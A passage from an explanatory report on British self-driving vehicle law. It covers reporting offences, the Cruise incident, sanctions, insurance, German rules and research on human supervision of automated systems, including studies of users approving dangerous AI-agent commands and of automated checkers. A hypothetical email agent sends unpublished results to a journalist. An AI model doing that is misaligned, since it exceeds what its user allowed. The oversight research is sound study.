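Under section 24, a company commits an offence if it gives the regulator information that is false or misleading in a way that matters to safety, even if it volunteered the information. It also commits an offence if it fails to provide safety information that a regulation or an information notice requires. Information matters to safety if it would change a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. Both offences also apply to companies still applying for a role.

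Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. The company has a due diligence defence if it can prove that it did everything reasonable to avoid committing the offence. Anybody, including a junior engineer, commits a separate offence if they destroy, hide or alter required information to keep accurate information from the regulator. The maximum penalty for each offence is five years in prison and an unlimited fine.

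Section 24 does not create a general duty to report dangers. Suppose a company discovers that its cars have trouble detecting motorcyclists against a low sun. If no regulation or notice requires it to report this, and it has told the regulator nothing misleading, it commits no offence by staying silent. Ministers could close this gap by requiring companies to report new dangers as they find them. A list of reportable dangers would omit those nobody had thought of, but if companies had to report anything relevant to safety, the regulator could receive more trivial reports than it could handle. Combining a list with a general duty to report serious dangers would probably work best, though companies would argue about what counts as serious.

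### When a hidden danger hurts somebody

Section 25 creates a graver offence, with a maximum of 14 years in prison, for cases where somebody dies or suffers serious injury. Suppose the same company applied for authorisation and left out the tests in which its cars failed to see motorcyclists. Eight months later, on a bright evening, one of the cars kills a motorcyclist. Prosecutors would have to prove four things:

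1. The company committed an offence under section 24, in this case by giving misleading test results.
2. Full results would have led a reasonable person to see a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, meaning one with an obvious risk of serious injury.
3. A vehicle with the relevant feature engaged was involved in an incident of that kind.
4. The incident killed or seriously injured somebody.

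They would not have to prove that ministers, given the full results, would have refused the authorisation. This matters because nobody can be sure what a regulator would have done with information it never had.

The company still has a defence if it proves that its offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk by the time of the crash, for example because a software update had fixed the problem. Lawyers would probably argue most about what counts as an incident "of that kind". If the car had hit the motorcyclist in fog, the company would say that the missing tests concerned sunlight, and the prosecution would reply that they concerned failing to see motorcyclists.

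### Finding a person to prosecute

A court cannot send a company to prison, so the long sentences matter only if individuals can be held criminally liable. The Act makes them liable in two ways.

Under section 15, ministers can require a company to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information it gives the regulator. Nobody can be nominated without their consent, and the Department for Transport expects companies to choose somebody senior. If the company commits an offence under section 24, or fails to comply properly with a notice, section 26 makes the nominated individual guilty too. Their only defence is to prove that they personally took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent the offence. For this purpose the court ignores any due diligence defence that the company has, so it could convict the individual even if it acquits the company.

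Section 27 covers senior managers, meaning people with a significant role in deciding how the company organises its activities. A senior manager is guilty if they consent to the company's offence or connive in it, which roughly means knowing about it and ignoring it.

| Who is accused | What prosecutors must prove under section 24 | What the accused can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company | It gave false or misleading safety information, or withheld information it had to provide | Prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence |
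| The nominated individual | The same, and that the person was responsible for that information | Prove their own precautions and diligence |
| A senior manager | The company's offence, the manager's role, and that the manager consented or connived | Raise a reasonable doubt about what they knew or agreed to |
| Anyone who destroys or alters information | The act, and the intention to keep accurate information from the regulator | Raise a reasonable doubt about their intention |

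The nominated individual is the easiest person to convict. Convicting a senior manager is much harder, because prosecutors need evidence of what the manager knew, and managers who expect trouble may avoid writing it down.

Making a nominated individual criminally liable for a company's reports could create a moral crumple zone, where that person takes the blame for failures they had little control over. A company might nominate someone with a senior title but no power to make the engineers answer questions. But the risk of prison also gives the nominated individual a strong reason to question a report before it goes out. The arrangement would be fairer if ministers also required companies to give that person access to the data and the authority to hold back a report.

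Sections 26 and 27 make the individual guilty of the section 24 offence itself. Although they do not mention the 14-year offence in section 25, that section applies to any person who has committed a section 24 offence. On this reading, a nominated individual could face 14 years in prison over a misleading report that somebody else wrote. No court has yet decided whether this reading is correct.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

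On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, the robotaxi company controlled by General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. It then failed to detect that she was underneath it, tried to pull over, and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

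Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how it had dealt with the authorities, and published the findings. More than 100 employees, including some who gave the briefings, knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. The briefers planned to play a video of the whole incident and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

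Cruise also sent the video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, the same day. But NHTSA's rules required a written description of events before, during and after the crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise left the dragging out of its reports on 3 and 11 October. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November.

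Several authorities then acted separately:

- California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023.
- The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) imposed a penalty of $112,500. Claims Journal (2024) reported that this was the most the law allowed, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days during which Cruise withheld information. Cruise had originally offered $75,000, and a CPUC ruling told it to explain why it should not pay more.
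- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty in September 2024, along with at least two years of extra reporting on Cruise's software, safety measures and traffic violations.
- Federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024. They agreed not to pursue the charge if Cruise met certain conditions for three years.

The three fines total about $2.1 million. Cruise paid the pedestrian $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024). Losing its permits probably hurt the company more than any fine, because it could no longer run driverless cars in the city where it was based. The chief executive and several other leaders left, and Cruise has since gone out of business.

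### What Britain could have done about Cruise

If Cruise had been a British ASDE, it would probably have committed an offence under section 24. The omission was relevant to safety because a car that drags someone after a collision is less safe than one that stays still. Cruise could have argued that its account was not misleading because the regulator also had the video. That argument has some force against a charge of giving misleading information, but much less against a charge of failing to provide required information if British regulations demanded a written description, as NHTSA did. Cruise would also have struggled to prove due diligence, because 100 employees knew what the report left out.

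The 14-year offence would not have applied, despite the pedestrian's serious injuries. Section 25 covers hidden risks that later cause harm, and she was already hurt when Cruise filed its first incomplete report. The offence might have applied if Cruise had kept its cars running and one of them had dragged somebody else before the company corrected its reports.

The nominated individual would have been in serious legal trouble. Anyone responsible for the written report would have had to show that they took all reasonable steps to get it right, and asking a few of those 100 colleagues seems like an obvious one.

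Convicting a senior manager would have been harder. Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the morning of 3 October, but prosecutors would have had to prove that a particular manager knew the report would omit it and went along with this. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to government. Cruise was paying for the review, so this conclusion deserves some caution. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a federal charge of filing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The charge was against the company, though, so it doesn't establish what any one manager intended.

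Cruise paid both a civil penalty and a criminal fine in the United States over its incomplete reports to NHTSA. Britain would also have had to choose between these, because section 36 bars a regulated body from receiving both a monetary penalty and a conviction under section 24 or 25 for the same conduct. A quick fine from the regulator could therefore prevent a later prosecution, even if worse evidence emerged.

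### Notices and fines

Few cases should need a criminal court. The Department for Transport wants the regulator to start with advice and warnings, and to use formal sanctions if these fail or clearly won't be enough.

A *compliance notice* requires a company to take steps to meet its obligations or make similar infractions less likely. A *redress notice* requires it to put right the effects on other road users. If the redress notice requires the company to pay somebody, that person can recover the money as a debt. The regulator can also impose a monetary penalty and increase it for each day that a failure continues.

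The regulator can impose these sanctions on operators as well as ASDEs. It cannot impose them on an ASDE for an infraction caused entirely by an operator's breach of its licensing requirements, but it still can if the software contributed at all.

Ministers must still set a maximum for the monetary penalties. The department has given examples of three methods from other laws:

| Method | Existing example | Maximum for a carmaker with £20 billion turnover | Maximum for a start-up with £1 million turnover |
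| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of turnover | 10%, for gas companies | £2 billion | £100,000 |
| Fixed sum | £2 million, for some breaches of wireless rules | £2 million | £2 million |
| Whichever is higher | £17.5 million or 4%, for data protection | £800 million | £17.5 million |

The "whichever is higher" method addresses the weaknesses of using only a fixed sum or only a share of turnover. A small fixed sum would barely affect a large carmaker, while a share of turnover could be tiny for a self-driving start-up, which can have thousands of engineers and hardly any sales. The Act also lets ministers count the turnover of connected companies, which would stop a large group from limiting its exposure by giving the ASDE role to a small subsidiary.

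### Investigating without blame

A company that expects a fine may tell the regulator no more than it has to. The Act therefore provides for separate inspectors, whose purpose is to find out why incidents happen and reduce the risk of more. Under section 61, that purpose does not include establishing blame or liability. The Department for Transport is modelling them on Britain's air, marine and rail accident investigators.

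The Cruise collision shows why this approach is useful. Quinn Emanuel found that the company's leaders had fixated on correcting media reports that their car, rather than the hit-and-run driver, had caused the accident. They were right about the first impact, but the important safety lesson was in what the car did next. Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. An inspector can investigate an incident like this even if the self-driving car was not at fault, and can also investigate near misses.

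Inspectors can require people to hand over information and can search premises, usually with a warrant. They can also require the police to let them interview a witness before the police do, including somebody the police suspect of a crime. They cannot impose sanctions, and companies will be free to ignore their recommendations. Their reports may not give an opinion on who was to blame, but can include findings from which a reader could infer it.

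The department plans a "data-sharing firewall" that would stop the regulator from obtaining the inspectors' evidence. An engineer could then tell an inspector that colleagues had ignored a fault without giving the regulator evidence against the company. The regulator would have to gather its own evidence, which would take time and money. Inspectors can publish safety information during an investigation, so the public would not have to wait for the regulator.

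It is unclear how safe the engineer would be. The Act generally stops prosecutors from using answers given to the regulator against the person who gave them, but for evidence given to inspectors, it leaves ministers to decide by regulation what courts may hear. Inspectors will also be civil servants appointed by the same Secretary of State who authorises the vehicles. The department says they will act independently, and the existing investigators already do so from within the department. That independence will matter most when a crash suggests that officials should not have authorised the car.

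### The insurer pays first

None of this compensates injured people quickly. After an ordinary crash, an injured person usually has to show that a driver was careless before the driver's insurer pays. When a car drives itself, there may be no careless driver, and suing a software company could take years.

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally responsible. So the victims do not have to work out whether the fault was in the sensors, the software or the brakes.

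Suppose the whole scheme is in force, and a self-driving car on the Leeds ring road changes lane and knocks a motorcyclist down. The motorcyclist's injuries and lost wages come to £60,000. The user-in-charge has a neck injury worth £4,000.

The insurer first asks the ASDE whether the car was driving itself. The car's records show that the feature was switched on at 17:42 and detected a collision at 17:58, and that nobody touched the controls in between. The insurer then needs to know whether the car caused the crash. Sensor data shows that the motorcyclist was alongside when the car began to steer across. The insurer pays the £60,000. If the motorcyclist had been speeding and a court held them one-fifth responsible, they would get £48,000.

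The user-in-charge can claim the £4,000 from the same insurer. Ordinary compulsory insurance does not cover a driver's own injuries, but the user-in-charge was not driving. They might get less if they contributed to the accident, for example by failing to install a software update.

Now suppose one line of the data, which the company controls, shows that the user-in-charge took the wheel at 17:57. The motorcyclist would then have to prove careless driving. The user-in-charge would pay the policy excess, might lose a no-claims discount, and would get nothing for the neck injury unless they had bought extra cover.

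The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission wanted companies to record when and where a self-driving feature switches on and off, along with transition demands and collisions, and to keep these records for 39 months. Injured people generally have three years to bring a claim, and the extra three months would allow time to retrieve the data. The commissions also wanted a legal duty to give insurers the data they need to settle claims fairly.

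Parliament did not impose that duty, but ministers can impose it through regulations. The Department for Transport says it will consider this where necessary and is also considering the 39-month rule. Both seem worthwhile. A few timestamps take up little space, though location records raise privacy concerns. Without a rule, a company could delete the evidence after a year, and a motorcyclist who claimed in the third year might be unable to show that the car had been driving itself.

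The government is still working out how to compensate people hit by uninsured self-driving cars. For ordinary cars, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which acts as insurer of last resort, makes sure victims of uninsured drivers can get compensation.

### Getting the money back

The Leeds insurer has now paid £64,000 and wants the company behind the software to repay it. It can claim for negligence or under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products even if they took care.

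The insurer's claim against the company is harder than the motorcyclist's claim. Under the 1987 Act, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. The company can point out that the self-driving test accepts a low risk of crashes, and that one bad lane change doesn't make the whole car defective. To respond, the insurer may need test results and design documents that the company holds. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Law Commission has cited reports that people struggle to win claims under the present product liability rules.

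If the insurer fails to recover the money from the company, the motorcyclist still keeps the payout, but the insurer bears the cost and motorists eventually pay it through their premiums. The company then has less financial reason to fix the fault. An insurer is at least better placed to sue than an injured person, because it has lawyers and can compare many similar crashes.

The Law Commission is reviewing these rules for England and Wales. Under its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), it is to consider emerging technology in particular, including AI. Its *Product liability* consultation paper came out on 8 October 2026, and people can respond until 14 January 2027, so any change in the law is some way off. Northern Ireland, however, will adopt the European Union's new product liability rules by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*, so different parts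 of the United Kingdom may treat the same defect differently.

The Law Commission proposes to keep the existing defences and update them for digital products. One of these protects a producer if it could not have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A software company could rely on this defence when its system fails in a way nobody had seen before, and the insurer would then bear the cost.

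Another proposal would help insurers of older cars. A claim under the 1987 Act must normally begin within ten years of the producer supplying the product. The Law Commission would restart that period when a producer substantially modifies the product, and extend it to 25 years for harm that stays hidden. Suppose a company sends a major software update to a nine-year-old car, and the update causes a crash four years later. The insurer would probably be too late to use the 1987 Act under the present rule, but would have six years left under the proposal.

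## Can people do the supervising that these roles assume?

Self-driving vehicles leave people with three kinds of work. London's safety drivers watch continuously, a user-in-charge must retake control when asked, and a remote assistant may approve or reject what the machine proposes. People who supervise AI agents do similar work.

The evidence suggests that people are poor at keeping watch for long periods. Most drivers can retake the controls within a few seconds, but they drive unsteadily for a while afterwards. People also seem to judge requests poorly when asked to approve many similar ones in a row.

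### Watching continuously

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours. Every few minutes it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to report these longer jumps. They missed about 16% of them in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

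Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton found the same pattern in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018). Their participants supervised a simulated self-driving car for 40 minutes and detected fewer hazards as the drive went on. Real supervision is probably harder, because a good system might go for weeks without a serious mistake. As the software improves, the person watching it has less to do and less reason to expect trouble.

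A different problem is *automation bias*, which means trusting a machine's output too much, even when there is evidence that it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. A safety driver can make a similar mistake by seeing a parked lorry ahead and assuming the car has detected it too.

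Drivers catch many problems. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected recordings from 364 people using driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision. They studied 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the takeovers where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off.

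In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou measured how soon the two would collide if they kept their current speeds. In 78.5% of these cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. The drivers didn't necessarily make things worse, because the gap was already shrinking and brakes take time to work. But a supervisor has to step in early enough that this time can shrink further without a crash. The recordings cover only people who took over, so they can't show how often drivers failed to notice a problem at all.

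A warning from the car may come too late to help. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found in real-vehicle tests that two cars alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane. Anyone using such a car has to watch the road the whole time.

### Retaking control when asked

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. On average, people took 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or the appearance of a hazard. The averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

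Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds, while reading or watching something without holding it added 0.29 seconds. This difference supports the British plan to allow built-in screens but not handheld phones. A few studies found that warnings people could hear or feel saved about 1.4 seconds compared with warnings they could only see.

Much of the variation comes from how much time people think they have. The slowest average in the review came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take back control when nothing was urgent. Those who had been reading a newspaper were slower and varied more than those monitoring the car. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*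 (2017). The slowest driver would have missed a ten-second deadline by more than 15 seconds, but might have been faster if given one.

Drivers can also take back the wheel sooner than they can drive well. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, tested drivers on a simulated motorway and analysed results from 37 of them. The automation switched off either after six minutes or when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both cases, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to hold a steady position in the lane. At 70 mph, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. Drivers steered more steadily when the handover came at a predictable moment.

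Other British trials found faster recoveries. According to Robohub's *Venturer driverless car project publishes results of first trials*, drivers returned to their normal driving within 10 to 20 seconds, and most measures stabilised within 20 to 30 seconds. But in the fastest simulator condition, most measures had not stabilised when the researchers stopped measuring at 55 seconds.

Practice doesn't remove the problem. Researchers at the University of Nottingham put 49 people through a simulated commute on five consecutive days. Drivers swerved noticeably after taking over, even with advance warning, and about half looked down to check that their feet were on the right pedals, ITS International reported. But they kept the car straight during an emergency handover in severe weather on the fourth day, perhaps because the danger made them more alert.

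A passenger can make a driver slower to respond. In *How Will Drivers and Passengers Interact in Future Automated Vehicles?*, Large, Harvey and Burnett (2024) observed 18 pairs of people playing cards, solving crosswords and watching videos together in the Nottingham simulator. Some drivers missed their motorway exit because they were absorbed in a game, yet drivers said afterwards that they were highly confident that they could resume control.

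### Is ten seconds enough?

Research on takeovers can help Britain decide whether to adopt the ten-second minimum in the United Nations lane-keeping rules. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers recommended anything from 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies that reported enough detail, the recommended period included, on average, 2.65 seconds for the driver to take over and a 6-second buffer. The total is 8.65 seconds, so ten seconds looks reasonable for a typical driver.

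But many drivers aren't typical. Some take much longer than most to take over, and Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times usually varied more when the average was longer. *Highly automated driving* found that working memory, which an ordinary driving test doesn't measure, was the main predictor of whether people avoided a collision when taking over.

The experiments may also make people look faster than they would be in real life. Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. People in a simulator know that researchers are testing them. They were also about a second faster the second time they had to take over, whereas a commuter might go months between urgent demands.

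Ten seconds seems defensible as a minimum for most people to get their hands back on the wheel, but it is too short for many of them to start driving steadily. Someone who takes over after nine seconds has met the deadline and is now legally the driver, but may steer poorly for another half a minute. Regulators should therefore test how people drive for at least a minute after a handover.

Giving drivers longer to respond to every demand wouldn't necessarily be safer. Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may treat a very early demand as a false alarm. They would prefer the car to predict how long the driver needs and then add a buffer. The better-tested predictors include where the driver is looking and whether their hands are free.

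The Department for Transport has asked whether transition demands should vary with the situation or with the person. The case for varying them with the situation is strong. A car approaching its planned exit can give a minute's notice before the formal demand, but it may not be able to give that much notice of a sudden storm. Varying them with the person is harder to justify until there is evidence that cars can reliably predict individual takeover times outside a laboratory.

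### Approving what a machine proposes

Recent studies suggest that people are often bad at approving a machine's proposed actions, though this should be the easiest supervising task. The machine stops, describes what it proposes to do and waits, so the person doesn't have to notice a silent failure or take the wheel of a moving car.

The largest experiment concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software and running commands on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

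Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker caught 89% of the same commands.

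The checker missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. At least in this experiment, asking a person to approve everything the checker had passed would have added very little protection.

Anthropic has an interest in these results, because it was using them to justify replacing human approval with the automated checker. The testers were also working on somebody else's project, where a mistake would do them no harm. Real users might take more care of their own files. But 62% had chosen to see fewer requests, by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands or turning off permission checks altogether. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, those with human approval were more than twice as likely to contain serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users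 chose their own settings and an AI model graded the harm.

Specialist knowledge does not fully protect people from being misled by an AI system's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave diagnostic advice from a chatbot to 44 doctors who each had at least 20 hours of training in using AI. One group received advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice contained no deliberate errors.

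Experienced users of agents seem to supervise them differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

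Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether people stopped the agent at the right moments. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also relied on Claude to classify these reasons. If these users have moved from approving to watching, they face the vigilance decrement instead. Most turns last under a minute, but the longest run for more than 45 minutes.

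The agent can also stop by itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. These questions work somewhat like transition demands, because the user can do other things until one arrives. But they protect the user only if the agent recognises that it needs help. An agent that confidently misunderstands its instructions will carry on without asking.

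### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an effective overseer needs the power to change what a system does, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. The last two roughly mean being able and willing to act. Time is a separate concern, because an overseer who meets all four conditions can still act too late.

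| Task | Knowledge of what is happening | Power to change it | Time | Will to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watching continuously | Fades as attention drifts | Good, if the controls work immediately | Often a few seconds, with no warning | Weakens when nothing goes wrong for weeks |
| Retaking control | Poor at first, because the person was doing something else | Full, once they take the controls | Known in advance, such as ten seconds | Usually strong, because the alarm is hard to ignore and missing it can bring legal trouble |
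| Approving actions | Depends on how clearly the request explains the consequences | Good before the action, but often poor afterwards | Flexible, though every pause delays the work | Weakens after many harmless requests |

An overseer can't make up for a missing condition by having more of another. Anthropic's testers could reject any command, but most approved the dangerous one. A remote assistant may understand exactly why a van is about to hit a bollard but be unable to stop it because the connection has failed.

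Retaking control does best on this test, mainly because the car has to keep driving safely while the person catches up. In the other two tasks, safety depends partly on the person's attention. An agent that waits for approval gives its user time to think, but someone with 50 requests to clear may not take that time.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving much of the human's work to before the agent starts. Its example is an agent that handles email for a professor who runs a research group. If she has to approve every reply, she saves very little time, but if she only checks monthly statistics, she may never learn that the agent has sent unpublished results to a journalist. She could instead write rules in advance about what is confidential, which messages the agent may answer and when it must ask her. Afterwards, she would inspect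 what it did and improve the rules.

This gives her more time and a better view of what matters to her, but she has to predict what could go wrong. She may leave out an important rule, or the agent may misread or break one. She also might not inspect the results carefully, so the proposal reduces the need for human attention but doesn't remove it.

### Can a duty to supervise do harm?

Lawmakers often require a human to oversee a risky automated system. The EU's AI Act, for example, makes this a central safeguard for high-risk AI. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks such rules can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that most rely on abilities that people don't have.

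Green's second, more troubling step is that if officials believe a human will catch the mistakes, they may adopt a system they would otherwise have rejected. Suppose a welfare office buys software that wrongly flags claimants for fraud, and the caseworker who must confirm each decision confirms nearly all of them. The office can say that a human made every decision, and when one is wrong, the caseworker is the obvious person to blame. Green wants the organisation to justify using the system at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews the decision to use it.

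Better design may make oversight work. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, covering 51 studies, found that takeover alerts cut response times by 64.7% and displays projected in front of the driver by 14.8%. With AI agents, it may help to ask people for fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with plans, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they have spotted a danger.

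Training has a more mixed record. The University of Nottingham and RAC Foundation's *Driver training for future automated vehicles* (2020) reports that trained drivers behaved in a more measured way and better understood the car's limits. But the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study had training too, and the chatbot's errors still misled many of them. Training seems to help people respond to a problem they know about more than it helps them notice one.

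Workload limits address the decline in attention more directly. Mackworth found that people largely avoided this decline when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. An employer could rotate remote staff in a similar way, or cap the number of approvals one person handles in a session. The cap might have to be low, because Anthropic's testers missed more than four out of five dangerous commands even at the start of a session.

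These measures cost money, and the person doing the supervising rarely controls the budget. In Tempe, Uber decided the crew size, and its safety drivers did not. A duty on the employer therefore makes more sense than telling the overseer again to pay attention. That duty could require the employer to set safe shift lengths, give overseers the authority to stop the system and protect them from punishment when they stop it unnecessarily.

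A company using AI agents could also be required to measure whether its staff catch mistakes. Airports already do this by adding fake images of weapons to the X-ray pictures of real bags and recording how often screeners spot them. The company could similarly insert harmless but dangerous-looking requests among those its staff review. This would meet part of Green's demand for evidence, and a company whose staff caught only one fake request in twenty would have little basis for treating their approval as a safeguard.

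Green's criticism applies much more strongly to cars that still need a supervisor, and to AI agents whose main protection is an "approve" button, than to Britain's user-in-charge. The presence of a user-in-charge can't help an unsafe car pass the self-driving test.

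## How do other laws divide the same responsibility?

Under Britain's self-driving law, a licensed operator is an organisation, and the staff in its control room hold no legal role. Germany gives much the same job to a qualified individual. British aviation law also relies on an individual, the remote pilot, as long as that person can intervene in the flight. In British banking, both the firm and a named senior manager can be responsible for the same failure. Of these three designs, only the banking rules have had years of everyday use.

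### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The bill aimed to move these vehicles from trials into regular operation. It divided responsibility among the manufacturer, the vehicle's registered keeper and a new role, the *technical supervisor*.

The Library of Congress (2021) describes the technical supervisor as a natural person (a human being, not a company) who can deactivate the vehicle and activate driving manoeuvres. The keeper does this job unless they delegate it. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) stresses that the supervisor does not replace the driver and need not watch the vehicle constantly. The vehicle must alert the supervisor when it needs a decision.

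Suppose the driverless van that couldn't read a police officer's gestures had stopped across a junction in Hamburg. German law would require it to propose manoeuvres to the supervisor and send data to help them judge the situation. The supervisor could approve one or choose another. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that the van must also check the supervisor's choice and refuse it if it would endanger people. If the radio link fails, the van must stop safely by itself.

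The person and the machine therefore check each other, which is better than relying on a human to click "approve". But both checks can fail together. If the van mistakes a bag of bricks for an empty bag, it may propose driving over the bag, and the supervisor may see nothing wrong on the screen.

The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a detailed ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, sets out what the supervisor must do after a vehicle stops. They must investigate why it stopped, and whether it needed to, before letting it continue. If a defect caused the stop, they must drive the vehicle manually until it is fixed. If the stopped vehicle is endangering traffic, as the van at the junction might be, clearing the road comes first, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the recorded data.

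The supervisor needs all of the following:

- a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering;
- training from the vehicle's manufacturer;
- a driving licence for that class of vehicle;
- a record that shows they are reliable, with no more than three penalty points.

Supervisors may use helpers who have three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. Every year, helpers must repeat the manufacturer's training and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. The ordinance requires this annual test only for helpers, although it seems closer to the job than an engineering degree, which is little evidence that somebody can interpret a police officer's hand signals.

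In Germany, the keeper, often a company, looks after the vehicle and provides the control room and its computers. Every day, before the vehicle starts work, somebody must test-drive it and then check its brakes, steering, lights, tyres and sensors. It also needs a full inspection every 90 days. The keeper applies to the local authority for approval of the area where the vehicle will drive. The manufacturer must analyse the hazards, write a safety concept and a catalogue of test scenarios, and get the vehicle itself approved. A British licensed operator would probably do most of what Germany divides between the keeper and the supervisor.

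### Who pays in Germany

Under German law, if the van knocks down a cyclist, the keeper is liable without proof of fault. The only general defence is *force majeure*, an extraordinary external event, which doesn't normally include a software failure. The keeper must have insurance, and the cyclist can claim directly from the insurer. Germany doubled the cap on the keeper's liability for injuries to €10 million for vehicles driving themselves.

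The supervisor is much less exposed to liability. German law presumes that an ordinary driver who causes damage was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. This presumption does not apply to the supervisor, so a cyclist who sued a supervisor would have to prove that the supervisor had broken a duty at least negligently. The keeper must also buy liability insurance that covers the supervisor.

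As in Britain, the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The German parliament's research service reports that these claims often fail because insurers have limited access to the system's data and can't prove what went wrong. The European Union's new product liability rules may help, because they explicitly treat software as a product.

### Five years without a permit

On 27 April 2026, nearly five years after the law passed, Germany's vehicle authority said no vehicle yet had a permit for regular driverless operation. It had approved about 250 test vehicles, some of which need a person ready to take over, and about 15 test projects were running in public transport.

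These trials reveal little about the technical supervisor's role as the law describes it, in which a person somewhere else waits for an alert. During a test of a driverless vehicle, the supervisor must be on site and monitor the vehicle constantly, which is much closer to Rafaela Vasquez's job in Tempe.

Companies have complained that the qualifications for supervisors and maintenance staff are too high, according to a 2024 study by the Fraunhofer IAO research institute. Continental, a car parts supplier, wants simpler monitoring duties. Bitkom, the German digital industry's trade body, asks lawmakers to let a company be the technical supervisor (*Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten*, 2026), which would bring Germany close to the British design. The lack of common international rules is probably a bigger obstacle than the supervisor's role. It was the main complaint in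 the studies and from the companies that the research service reviewed. Without common rules, manufacturers can't sell the same vehicle across borders.

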